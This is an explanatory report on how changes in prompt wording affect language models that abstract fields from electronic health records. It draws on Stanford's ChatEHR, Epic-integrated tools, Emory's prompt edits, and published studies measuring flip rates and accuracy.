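# Prompt sensitivity in the validation of language models that review electronic health records

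## Chart abstraction and the effect of prompt wording

Chart abstraction means reading a patient's medical record and entering defined facts, such as the date of a diagnosis or a disease subtype from a fixed list, into structured fields. Hospitals, registries and research groups have long employed trained abstractors to do this, and some now use large language models for part of the work. A model needs written instructions, called a prompt, and its answers can change when someone rewords the prompt without meaning to change the question. Researchers have mostly tested these systems with one prompt at a time, so a model that tested well may perform worse after a vendor or hospital team edits the wording.

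### What an abstractor does

AHRQ's *Obtaining Data and Quality Assurance* (2020), a chapter in a US health-research agency's guide to patient registries, defines manual abstraction as the extraction of clinician-reported data by someone other than the clinician who saw the patient. Height, weight and white cell count are simple to copy. Most other items take judgment, so a registry writes a data dictionary that defines each field. For "current smoker", the dictionary must state whether substances other than tobacco count and how recently the patient must have smoked.

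Take this invented note:

> Follow-up visit. 51-year-old woman, multiple sclerosis since 2009. Relapses in 2011 and 2014, none since. Walking has worsened slowly over the past two years; now uses a cane. MRI unchanged. Continue current treatment.

The field to fill is multiple sclerosis subtype, with the six permitted answers that Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, used at the data company Century Health:

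- clinically isolated syndrome (a single first attack)
- relapsing-remitting (attacks with recovery between them)
- primary progressive (steady worsening from the start)
- secondary progressive (steady worsening after a relapsing phase)
- Not Documented
- Unknown

A neurologist would probably suspect secondary progressive disease here, but no clinician has recorded a subtype. An abstractor who must record only what the note states should therefore enter Not Documented, while one with a looser rule would enter secondary progressive, and neither would have misread the note. AHRQ warns of this kind of disagreement and asks registries to train abstractors on standard test charts and to report how well the abstractors agree.

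The entries have several uses. The American College of Cardiology runs heart-disease registries, and its *Unlock the Power of Your Data* promotes a vendor's tool that pre-fills the registry form from clinical notes for an abstractor to process. Researchers also base whole studies on abstraction. *Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes thirty US sites that abstracted the records of about 1,800 infants with opioid withdrawal, with up to 312 fields each. For quality reporting, the *Fiscal Year 2028 Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Guide* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires hospitals or their vendors to abstract a measure of sepsis care. Hospitals that fail the program's requirements lose a quarter of their yearly payment increase. A clinic could also use the subtype field to identify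 patients whose treatment is due for review, in which case a wrong entry could directly affect a patient's care.

Garza and colleagues point out that an incorrect but plausible value, such as "secondary progressive" in the invented case, passes every automatic range check and can be found only by returning to the record. Their sites trained abstractors and had a second person redo a sample of cases blind, which gave an error rate of about 1% across all fields, or 3% across the fields that held data. Accuracy was lower in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), where two residents, a fellow and a medical student reviewed charts by hand and matched the reference standard (the answers treated as correct) only 68% of the time. When the same four corrected a model's output instead, their agreement with the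 reference standard rose to 89%, and the median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6. The two studies used different fields and scoring, so their error rates of 3% and 32% are not directly comparable. The gap does mean that "as good as a human abstractor" is a loose standard unless somebody names the abstractor and the field.

### The layers between record and answer

Different people control the pieces around the model, and each piece can alter the entry for the invented note.

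| Layer | What it settles | A change that could alter the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | Which notes reach the model | The search misses an older letter that names the subtype |
| Vendor default | The supplier's prompt template and settings | The template asks for the "most likely" subtype |
| Hospital template | The hospital's own fixed instructions | A new rule favors the assessment section of the note |
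| Local edits | One team's changes to those instructions | An abstractor adds "do not infer" |
| Schema | The fields and permitted answers | The hospital drops Unknown from the list |
| Model version | Which release of the model runs | The supplier switches to a newer release |
| Output parsing | How software turns the reply into an entry | The software does not recognize "SPMS" |

A configuration is all of this together, and it is what a hospital tests. Retrieval is a large part of it. The patients in the database that Neuse and colleagues rebuilt had a median of 269 notes each. Their pipeline dropped notes with irrelevant titles, gave the rest to the model in separate chunks, and merged the answers by fixed rules. Changing a merging rule could therefore change a database entry even if the prompt stayed the same.

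Prompts grow a good deal between first draft and use, as Chen, Maddali and colleagues show for lung disease notes at Stanford in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*. One of their prompts began as three sentences: a question about hospitalization for respiratory problems, a one-line definition, and an instruction to answer only yes or no. The final version lists seven qualifying causes and excludes emergency room visits. A physician developed it by reading the model's mistakes on ten patients and adjusting the rules until the model made none on those ten, which took about three to five rounds per prompt.

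The same study also had problems with the two layers furthest from the prompt, the model version and the interpretation of replies. Stanford's gateway sent requests for OpenAI's models to an alias such as "gpt-4o" and did not return the exact model snapshot behind it, so a team could repeat an identical prompt months later on a different model and have no record of the change. When the researchers asked for one disease class out of several, the models sometimes returned an abbreviation or a ranked list of candidates. Chen and colleagues had to count any reply containing "unclassifiable" as unclassifiable and otherwise take the first class listed, although another equally reasonable rule would have produced different data.

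### What counts as prompt sensitivity

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers change when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. "Which MS subtype does this note document?" and "State the MS subtype recorded in this note" are equivalent. "Which MS subtype does this patient have?" is a different question because it invites inference, and it has a different right answer for the invented note. The emergency-room rule at Stanford also changes the definition. If the answers change after an edit like that, the model may be working properly.

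The usual measure of prompt sensitivity is the flip rate, the share of cases whose answer changes between a base prompt and a reworded one. A tester using several rewordings can either average over every pairing of a case with a reworded prompt (the pairwise rate) or count a case as flipped if any rewording changes its answer. The second count rises as rewordings are added, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without the number of rewordings and the counting rule. In *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about medical images, one model's flip rate by the "any" rule was 12.4% for questions with three paraphrases and 18.2% for questions with five, while its pairwise rate stayed at 4.8%.

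A model's answer can change even when the prompt does not. The model picks each piece of text by probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always takes the likeliest option. Chen and colleagues ran every note and question through each model ten times and found that agreement between runs was close to 100% at temperature 0, and from 93% to 100% for reasoning models fixed at 1.0. Even at zero, a cloud service does not guarantee identical output. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of clinical notes, attributes this to rounding differences in parallel arithmetic, requests that run on different hardware, and early changes that alter the rest of a long output. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), this noise is negligible where the model's probability for a piece of text is near 0 or 1 and significant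 between 0.2 and 0.8, so it presumably affects borderline charts most. A tester therefore needs repeat runs of the unchanged prompt as a baseline. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt variant only once, so they treat their estimate of the prompt's effect as an upper bound.

The wording of patient notes varies, as the wording of prompts does. One neurologist writes "SPMS" and another writes "now in the progressive phase". A test of prompt sensitivity keeps the note fixed and changes only the instructions. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, studied the other kind of variation by rewording medical questions and cases. Much of their effort went into checking that the meaning stayed the same, because standard similarity scores can rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as close.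 They kept a rewording only if it and the original each implied the other, then added a second model's judgment and a clinician's audit. Reworded instructions need equally careful checks that their meaning has not changed.

### Why accuracy does not reveal it

Suppose a hospital asks a yes/no question of 20 notes, say whether the note documents a progressive course, and tries two equivalent prompts.

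| | Notes 1–16 | Notes 17–18 | Notes 19–20 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | right | wrong | right | 90% |
| Prompt B | right | right | wrong | 90% |

Prompts A and B each give the wrong answer on 2 of the 20 notes, so both are 90% accurate. Because the question is yes/no and the prompts err on different notes, 4 of the 20 answers change when the hospital replaces A with B, a flip rate of 20%. If both prompts had erred on the same 2 notes, the flip rate would have been zero, with the same accuracy.

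Accuracy limits how often two prompts can disagree, because at least one must be wrong whenever they do. Two prompts that are each 98% accurate can differ on at most 4% of cases, so the argument for a separate test of prompt sensitivity weakens as accuracy on a field approaches 100%. The flip rate, however, doesn't show which answer is right. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) likewise notes that a low Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between prompts means another engineer's rewording would not reproduce the extracted value, though that value may still be correct.

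Real models behave like the example. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models, with random sampling switched off. Accuracy typically moved by 5 points or less, but the grade changed on up to 23% of questions. On one factual benchmark, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by only half a point, although the grade changed on 16% of the questions. The grades on that benchmark included "not attempted", so some of the changes were between a wrong answer and a refusal.

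In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring software that rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. Under rigid scoring, one model's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second model judged whether the answer had the right meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. That is a strong result about average scores, but when people graded a sample of answers, the verdict was the same across all 12 templates for only 73% of questions. The researchers find this reassuring, but a registry has more reason to worry about the other 27%, because each of its rows is a patient. The format problem also matters to hospitals, because when their own parsing software misreads an answer, the error goes into the database.

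Newer models are still sensitive to prompt wording. Romanou and colleagues tested two leading models of 2025 on multiple-choice benchmarks. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by about 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum. Typos and spacing errors lowered it more, by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. Because these are changes in average scores, the number of answers that changed could be larger than they suggest, for the reason given above.

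Testing with several prompts became an explicit program in 2024. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, ran 20 models on 39 tasks under thousands of reworded instructions and found that both the scores and the ranking of models depended on the wording. They made an exception for developers who will embed a single fixed template, who can look for the best one and check it on fresh samples. This exception would also cover hospitals if their templates stayed fixed, but that is doubtful where a vendor, a hospital and a local team can all edit them. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured prompt sensitivity on single cases rather than whole benchmarks, by averaging the difference in correctness over every pair of prompts. A later survey of the field, in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), still describes models that do worse on valid phrasings that were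 absent from their training.

### Confidence and declining to answer

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. Suppose a model reads 100 notes and gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If it is well calibrated, 54 of the first group and 24 of the second are right. If only 48 of the first group are right, the model is overconfident by 10 points in that group, and the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by group size, is 6 points (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0). Calibration is a group average, like accuracy, so two prompts can both be well calibrated and still disagree about individual notes. The evidence on whether confidence predicts stability is mixed. Zhuo and colleagues found that more confident answers changed less when prompts were reworded. In the 16 open models that Alkaeed and colleagues tested, shifts in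 confidence were only weakly associated with changes in the answer.

Abstention means that the system gives no answer and passes the case to a person. In the example, the 40 less certain notes would go to an abstractor. Not Documented, by contrast, is an answer about the note, and it is wrong if the subtype appears further down the page. If the schema has no separate option for abstaining, the model may enter Not Documented or Unknown both when the chart lacks the information and when the model is uncertain, and anyone who later analyzes the data cannot tell these cases apart.

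In selective prediction, a model answers only the cases that pass a confidence cutoff and abstains on the rest. With a cutoff of 80%, the well-calibrated model answers 60 of the 100 notes, an answer rate of 60%, and gets 54 of them right. Its accuracy is 90%, compared with 78% if it had answered every note, but 6 wrong entries still reach the database with no human check. Someone can choose the cutoff directly or use conformal prediction, a family of methods that derives it from labeled cases for a stated error rate. Either way, the cutoff is specific to the prompt in use at the time. If a reworded prompt lowers the confidence on 20 of those 60 notes to 75%, the answer rate drops to 40% and the abstractors' queue grows from 40 notes to 60, even if none of the model's answers change.

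## Who controls the prompt: Stanford's ChatEHR and vendor-supplied chart tools

A test result applies to the prompt that was tested, so it matters who can change that prompt afterwards. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR gives a language model access to a patient's whole record, and control of the prompt differs between its two parts. In one, staff write a prompt once and run it on many patients, while in the other each clinician types a question. Many other hospitals use tools from their record software vendor, and the vendor, the hospital or both may write those prompts.

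### Stanford's fixed automations

In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) define an automation as a fixed combination of prompts and code that performs one task, such as finding inpatients who could move to a less intensive unit. Stanford has seven in routine use. In the team's experience, automations work well when the prompt rarely changes, the input data are fixed, and clinicians can check the output against known answers.

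Each new automation has its own test set of patient identifiers, the relevant records, the prompt, and labels that clinicians have settled. The team reruns the set whenever a supplier updates or retires the model, and uses the new scores to decide what to run next. It also periodically re-extracts some of the test patients' records and compares them with the originals, which can expose a broken data feed or a change in how clinicians write notes.

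One easily overlooked layer of the configuration is the software that chooses a model by the length of the record and splits any record too long for that model. With the same prompt, two patients' records could therefore go to different models, or one could be read whole and the other in pieces. A test set of short records would not reveal these differences.

Most of Stanford's published performance figures measure how often clinicians agreed with the automation. They agreed with 81% of its suggestions for hospice care and 77.9% of those for shared care of surgical patients. These figures cover only patients the automation flagged, so they provide little information about eligible patients it missed. The surgical-site infection automation deliberately flags many more charts than have infections, with a target of about one confirmed infection for every ten charts flagged. According to Shah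 Lab, the Stanford group's own site, it reduces chart review by 40%.

Of the published results, those on infection surveillance are the closest to chart abstraction. Shah and colleagues name abstraction as one use of ChatEHR and say they may track abstraction time, but they give no accuracy figures for abstracted fields. A registry that wanted to copy Stanford's approach would have a good testing routine to follow, but it could not estimate its likely error rate from the published results.

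The pilots show that a prompt can need a lot of work before a team freezes it. In an ear, nose and throat clinic, about two-thirds of the model's pre-visit summaries were usable. For nurses' end-of-shift summaries, one in eight was usable, and the team had to make significant changes to the prompt and the data supplied with it.

### Stanford's chat window

In September 2025 Stanford opened the chat component of ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians. By the time of the paper, 1,075 people had finished the training and become routine users, and they had held 23,000 sessions in roughly three months. The user selects the data sources and time range and then types a question, so each clinician controls the wording of the prompt and part of the retrieval.

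Stanford still controls the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every question. To choose it, the team tested three candidates. With each one, the model answered five questions about each of ten patients. A physician scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, and the team chose the prompt with the highest total. That is a reasonable way to pick a prompt, but a total, like an accuracy figure, cannot show how many of the 50 answers changed from one prompt to another.

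Some of the questions clinicians type closely resemble chart abstraction. "Record review" accounted for 27.6% of queries, and the paper's example is "any recent chemotherapy for this patient?" A registry's data dictionary would define "recent", but in the chat window the model has to interpret it. A colleague who asks about chemotherapy "in the past year" is asking a different question.

Clinicians also phrase the same request in different ways. Shah and colleagues point out that "Summarize this patient's medical history" and "What is this patient's medical history?" ask for the same thing, although their software classes the first as summarization and the second as question answering. Users gave a thumbs up to 67.3% of the rated summarization answers and 77.3% of the rated question-answering ones. This gap doesn't establish that wording matters, because the two classes contain different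 questions about different patients, and only about 5% of users left any feedback. Testing the effect of wording would require running both versions on the same charts.

The paper's most specific error figures are for summaries, which the team measured in four steps:

1. It took a 10% sample of conversations from September 9 to December 1, 2025, and found 719 summaries in it.
2. Software cut each summary and the patient's record into overlapping pieces of 500 characters, and retrieved up to 200 pieces of the record that most resembled each piece of the summary.
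3. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the retrieved text supported every clinically relevant fact in that piece.
4. The unsupported facts went into two groups: hallucinations, which have no basis in the record, and inaccuracies, which contradict it.

Summaries contained an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies, and half of them had at most one unsupported claim of either kind. The July 2025 pilot had similar averages, 0.74 and 1.75. Staff who reviewed the pilot's errors found that most involved the order of events, numbers such as lab values, who had done what, or the overall plan of care.

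These are one prompted model's estimates of another's mistakes, so they also depend on the wording of the judge's instructions. A true statement can count as a hallucination if the search fails to retrieve the passage that supports it. The larger gap for chart abstraction is that the method checks only what a summary contains. If only one letter in the chart names a patient's MS subtype and the summary leaves it out, the omission doesn't lower the score, and an abstractor who relied on the summary would enter Not Documented.

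### Tools from the record vendor

Few hospitals have a team that could build ChatEHR. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) uses a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals to estimate that 77% of US hospitals use generative AI and 61% have it integrated with the electronic record. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports a comparable integration figure of 31.5% a year earlier.

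The survey had no category for registry abstraction, but it covered other tasks that involve reading the chart. 45% of hospitals use AI to suggest billing codes from the chart, 33% to summarize it for a nursing handoff, and 26% to summarize it when a patient moves between care settings. Among hospitals with generative AI, 61% have tools from their record vendor, 85% from another company, and 29% from their own staff. Richwine and colleagues suspect that "self-developed" AI is mostly commercial models that hospitals have modified, for example by adding their own prompts. If so, roughly a fifth of US hospitals (29% of the 77% with generative AI) may be writing their own prompts.

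How many of these hospitals test the tools on their own patients is unknown. The national figures on local evaluation cover predictive AI, which calculates risk scores for events such as readmission. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, give these shares of the hospitals that used it in 2024:

| Type of local evaluation | At least a few models | All or most models |
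|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Checks after the tool goes live | 79% | 58% |

Eighty percent of the same hospitals used predictive models from their record vendor. Generative tools are newer and harder to score than a risk model, so evaluation rates for them may well be lower. Everson and colleagues also looked at hospitals that used generative AI in 2024 or planned to within a year. Those that did all three kinds of evaluation for most of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to be using generative AI already than those that did only one kind. Hospitals whose vendor supplied their predictive models were 22 percentage points more likely to be using it than those that relied only on other sources. These are correlations from one year, but they are consistent with many hospitals starting to use a tool because it comes with their record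 software.

That software usually comes from Epic, which supplies a little over half of US hospitals. The health-technology research firm KLAS interviewed leaders at 30 Epic customers for its report *Epic AI*, which concludes that most of the tools need validation and tuning. Customers asked for clearer guidance on what to validate and monitor, and some felt they were writing their own rules for governing certain tools.

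Epic offers a free, open-source testing suite. In an article written before its 2025 user meeting, the company describes it as a way for health systems to validate AI models, from Epic or anyone else, across different populations and workflows. Epic later added a tool for assessing AI-written patient summaries, probably the rating instrument that University of Wisconsin and Epic researchers describe in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025). Epic's article does not mention rewording a prompt and counting the answers that change, though a hospital could presumably choose to run the suite once for each version of a prompt and compare the results.

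### How much of the prompt a customer can edit

Who controls the prompt depends on the tool, even among Epic's tools. UC San Diego did not control the prompt when it tested Epic's chart-summary tool in August and September 2024. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, report that every site got the same fixed prompt and a March 2023 version of GPT-4, which limited the notes and summary to a combined 8,192 tokens (a few thousand words). Ten physicians wrote comments on 147 summaries. They noted missing information 46 times and hallucinations or errors only 5 times, so a check for unsupported claims, like Stanford's, would have missed the most common problem. One of the errors was the wrong severity for a narrowed heart valve, the kind of fact that a heart registry records.

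Kahl and colleagues think the shared prompt probably caused some of the omissions, because emergency physicians and primary care physicians look for different things in a chart. They want separate prompts for each department and use. That might well produce better summaries, but a hospital would have many more prompts to test.

Another of Epic's summary tools drafts the account of a hospital stay. At NYU Langone, Epic handled the integration and the hospital's team designed the prompt after weeks of internal discussion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

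The fullest public record of local prompt edits comes from Emory Healthcare in Georgia, where the prompts were for drafting replies to patients' messages rather than abstracting charts. A clinician reads each draft before it is sent, and a message can have many acceptable replies, whereas a registry field normally has one right entry. Emory's experience is therefore evidence of how often hospital prompts change and why, but not of how many abstracted values would change with them.

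*Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring* (Snider, 2026) lists what Emory's team added to and removed from the original prompts. One deleted sentence was "Simply respond with a request that the patient schedule an appointment." The team added instructions to write as an experienced clinician in the department, use the patient's allergies and appointments, and leave a marked gap for the clinician to fill. The team validated 200 messages in August 2024 and went live the next month.

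In May 2025 Emory replaced its long prompts with snippets, short instructions that the software combines to suit each message. There are 16 message categories, and one message can belong to several. For a question about changing a dose after a blood test, for example, the software uses the snippets for both medication and results. If every category has its own snippets, messages with one or two categories can produce 136 different prompts (16 single categories and 120 pairs), so 200 messages would test each prompt fewer than two times on average.

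The model also changed, from GPT-3.5 when Emory started in July 2024 to GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and, by April 2026, GPT-5.1. With GPT-5.1, the drafts became wordy, used unnecessary lists, often invited further discussion, and tended to add advice in case symptoms got worse. The fix was to revise two snippets and create three, including one that instructs the model to leave out precautionary emergency advice unless another instruction asks for it.

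That last change affects much more than tone. It is easier to defend at Emory, where policy requires staff to phone patients who mention symptoms that need investigation, than it would be at a hospital that copied the snippet but not the policy.

UNC Health had earlier done something similar, with ten clinicians testing Epic's message tool before it went live. *How UNC Health’s Epic InBasket pilot*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes weekly meetings where UNC gave Epic feedback, and describes prompt changes as a manual way to build that feedback into the drafts.

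Price also affects who writes the prompt. In a news article reprinted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026), Stanford's Nigam Shah said the hospital would not build its own version of an Epic tool that was good enough and cost nothing extra. He did not expect Epic to build Stanford's more specialized automations. Either the vendor or the hospital could write the prompts for chart abstraction. A vendor has good reason to supply a prompt for a national registry's form, but much less reason to write one for a variable that only one research group needs.

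### Why not freeze one configuration?

A hospital could accept everything above and still see no need to test reworded prompts. It would fix one configuration, measure its accuracy on local charts and forbid changes. No other wording would ever be used for a patient, so the model's answers to other wordings would not matter. The effort would be better spent on labeling charts. If a field is about 95% accurate, 200 labeled charts give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, and 800 reduce it to 1.5.

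This is a good argument, and researchers on both sides of the subject accept parts of it. Mizrahi and colleagues made their exception for a single fixed template for much the same reason. Kahl and colleagues expect similar results at other hospitals because Epic's prompt is the same everywhere. If a configuration stays fixed and its test set resembles the patients it will be used on, a hospital learns more from measuring accuracy directly than from a flip rate. Stanford's automations come close to meeting these conditions.

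A validated setup is hard to keep fixed. Model retirement is the hardest change to avoid, since a hospital can't keep using a model that its supplier has switched off. Emory's message tool went through four model upgrades in 21 months. Keeping an old model also has drawbacks. At UC San Diego, where the model was about a year and a half old, 27 comments concerned technical limits, such as a summary that had room for only two notes. A new model can change the extracted answers even when the prompt stays the same, so the old accuracy figure no longer applies. Stanford's remedy of rerunning the labeled test set is the right one and needs no reworded prompts. But the hospital has to know that the model has changed, and the alias problem that Chen and colleagues described at Stanford can prevent this. If the new model needs new instructions, as GPT-5.1 did at Emory, the hospital also has to change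 the frozen prompt.

Local edits are more frequent and easier to miss. Strictly, each one creates a new configuration that needs its own validation, and medical-device or clinical-safety rules may require a record of the change. But a team that adjusts its wording every week is unlikely to label a new set of charts each time. Measuring the flip rate requires no labels. The team can run the old and new prompts on 500 recent charts and have an abstractor read only the charts whose answers differ. At ChatEHR's average of $0.16 a query, the 1,000 queries would cost $160. If 20 answers change, the abstractor reads 20 charts instead of 500, though this won't reveal errors that both prompts make. Testing several rewordings in advance would also show which fields are so sensitive to wording that even small edits need checking.

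When a vendor takes a frozen prompt to another hospital, the notes, local abbreviations, templates and searchable documents change. Kahl and colleagues expect similar results, but their evidence comes from one health system and ten physicians. Testing reworded prompts on the first hospital's notes would do little to check that expectation. The second hospital needs its own labeled charts, and if the results are disappointing, its staff will probably want to edit the prompt.

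The objection fails for free-text use, because there is no configuration to freeze. Stanford's 1,075 routine users can each ask about chemotherapy in their own words, over whatever time range they select. Since September 1, 2026, a link between ChatGPT and Epic records has offered the same freedom at other hospitals. Heymann (2026), writing for the analyst firm Galen Growth, stresses that the link is read-only, so it puts no note, order or code into the chart. An abstractor can still type ChatGPT's answer into a registry form. To learn how often such answers depend on the phrasing, a hospital would have to collect the different ways its staff ask for one fact and run them all on the same charts. ChatEHR's logs of real queries would be a good source of these phrasings.

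## Prompt wording tested against clinicians' labels, 2024 to 2026

Four studies measured how changing the prompt affects the accuracy of facts drawn from patient records. Each ran several prompts on the same records and compared the results with settled labels. The effects range from almost nothing to a near-total loss of accuracy, depending largely on the model and on what the researchers changed.

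### Twelve clinicians write their own prompts

For *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings* (2024), Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues hired twenty doctors, nurses and other medical professionals from countries including the United States, Nigeria and the Philippines. Each read a description of a task and a fictitious note, then wrote the instruction they would give a model. The instruction only had to produce a valid label or a list. After the team dropped people who wrote unusable instructions or left tasks unfinished, twelve remained, each with a prompt for all 16 tasks.

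Ten tasks were yes/no questions, such as whether a patient has asthma or abuses alcohol. One of these was to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of notes, which isn't abstraction because the notes don't yet contain the answer. Six other tasks asked for a list, such as the drugs in a note. Each task used 86 to 514 records from public research collections that already had labels.

For yes/no tasks, the researchers report AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For lists, they report F1, which combines precision (the share of listed items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that the model lists) and also has a maximum of 1. The gap between the best and worst of the twelve prompts reached 0.6 AUROC on the yes/no tasks and 0.4 F1 on the lists.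 Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the worst prompt in the 0.6 gap scored 0.4 or lower, which is worse than guessing.

Those figures come from the most sensitive combinations of model and task, and the gap between the best and worst prompts tends to grow with the number of prompts. The standard deviation across prompts is a better guide to a typical difference. For Mistral 7B, the steadiest of the seven models on yes/no tasks, it was 0.011 for diabetes but 0.178 for whether a patient can make decisions, so a hospital that tested only the diabetes field would have overestimated the model's stability.

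Three of the seven models had extra training on medical text, and the researchers compared each with a general-purpose counterpart. The general-purpose models mostly scored higher. The paper's results for the yes/no tasks only weakly support its claim that the clinical models are especially brittle. Averaged over the ten tasks, the standard deviation was about 0.10 for both Clinical Camel and its counterpart, Llama 2 13B. Asclepius was slightly steadier than its counterpart (0.09 against 0.11). MedAlpaca was less steady than Alpaca (0.08 against 0.06), but Alpaca scored near chance on most tasks and had little room to get worse.

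The gaps between patient groups also changed with the wording of the prompt. On the mortality task, AUROC for Asclepius differed by up to 0.35 between White and non-White patients and by up to 0.19 between men and women. A hospital could therefore widen such a gap with an edit that seemed harmless. How much it might widen is very uncertain, because only 49 of the 160 patients were non-White. AUROC compares patients who died with those who survived, so the result for this group depends on a small number of deaths.

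Part of the spread probably comes from the scoring. On the yes/no tasks, the researchers chose the permitted label with the highest first-token probability instead of reading the model's written answer. Hua and colleagues name this kind of scoring as another source of exaggerated prompt sensitivity. Because requests were limited to 2,048 tokens, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues also split long notes into pieces and counted a patient as positive if the model answered yes for any piece. A prompt that made the model slightly more likely to answer yes therefore had several chances per long note to cause a false positive.

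These weaknesses make the 0.6 a poor estimate for a current product. The observation about people is more reliable. With one of the models, only about half of the twelve people beat the median prompt with any consistency, and experience with language models did not fully explain who did. However, none of them saw the model's answers, which a hospital team would normally see.

### Three later studies

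The later studies are closer to what a registry does. In *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text*, McMurry, Phelan and colleagues (2025) searched emergency department notes for 11 respiratory symptoms. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026) looked for 17 neurological problems, such as weakness, tremor and falls. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values*, Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues (2026) extracted pressure readings from Portuguese reports on the heart's arteries.

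| Study | Records and models in the prompt test | Reference standard | What changed | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues | 86–514 records per task; seven open models | Labels in public datasets | Twelve people's instructions | 0.6 AUROC, 0.4 F1 |
| McMurry and colleagues | 103 notes; GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B, Mixtral | Pairs of experts, mean kappa 0.96 | Amount of chart-review guidance; output parsing | In a supplement only |
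| Hier and colleagues | 10 notes; GPT-5.2 | A student and a neurologist, who settled disagreements | Temperature; length of definitions and rules | 0.048 F1 |
| Morgado and colleagues | 1,342 reports; Llama 3, Mistral, GPT-OSS, MedGemma | Cardiology residents | Layout of the answer template | 0.560 F1 |

McMurry and colleagues wrote five prompts of increasing detail. In the simplest, they told the model to act as a chart reviewer, and in the next they added basic rules. Two more added criteria for including or excluding each symptom. The longest combined all of these and was close to the guidelines the human reviewers had used. The researchers ran each prompt with four methods of turning replies into a table, two for plain text and two for JSON, a format that pairs each field name with a value. This made 20 combinations for each model.

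JSON worked best for all four models, but the best prompt varied. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did best with the simplest prompt, GPT-4 with the one containing the inclusion criteria, and Mixtral with the one containing the exclusion criteria. The main article gives scores only for each model's best combination of prompt and format, so it doesn't show how much scores varied between combinations. A tuned prompt can work well on notes other than those used to choose it. GPT-4's F1 was 0.908 on the notes used to choose the prompt, 0.914 on 202 other notes from the same Boston hospital, and 0.940 on 308 notes from 21 Indiana emergency departments. But because the best prompt differed between models, a hospital may have to retune its prompt when its supplier changes the model.

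The task in the multiple sclerosis study often resembles an abstractor's, since a neurologist may describe a patient's clumsiness without writing "ataxia". A pre-medical student and a senior neurologist separately labeled 100 notes and disagreed on 165 of 1,700 answers. The neurologist then settled those disagreements, siding with the student 72 times. Against this reference standard, GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.78 for the student and 0.83 for the neurologist. The neurologist had an advantage because the reference standard included their own decisions on the disputed answers.

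Hier and colleagues tested prompts on only 10 of the 100 notes. Shorter definitions raised F1 from 0.601 to 0.633, and shorter rules raised it from 0.590 to 0.609. The largest difference, from 0.590 to 0.638, came from raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 rather than from changing the wording. The paper reports no repeat runs, so the smaller differences may be chance. The researchers call the differences modest and advise caution because the sample was small.

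Morgado and colleagues made the most controlled comparison, changing only the layout of the template in the prompt and keeping the temperature at 0. The reports they used record two indices of how far a narrowing restricts blood flow, which help cardiologists decide whether to widen an artery. Each report has ten fields, one for each index in each of five vessel categories, and most are blank. One template put all ten fields in a flat list, while the other nested the two indices under a heading for each artery.

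The table below shows results for prompts without worked examples, plus one case in which the prompt included examples with deliberately impossible values. The estimated number of correct entries is the product of the published recall, the published value accuracy and the 1,820 measurements in the reference standard.

| Model | F1, flat | F1, nested | Correct values, flat | Correct values, nested |
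|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.877 | 0.881 | about 1,510 | about 1,520 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.878 | 0.817 | about 1,520 | about 1,400 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.874 | 0.714 | about 1,510 | about 1,300 |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.880 | 0.692 | about 1,510 | about 940 |
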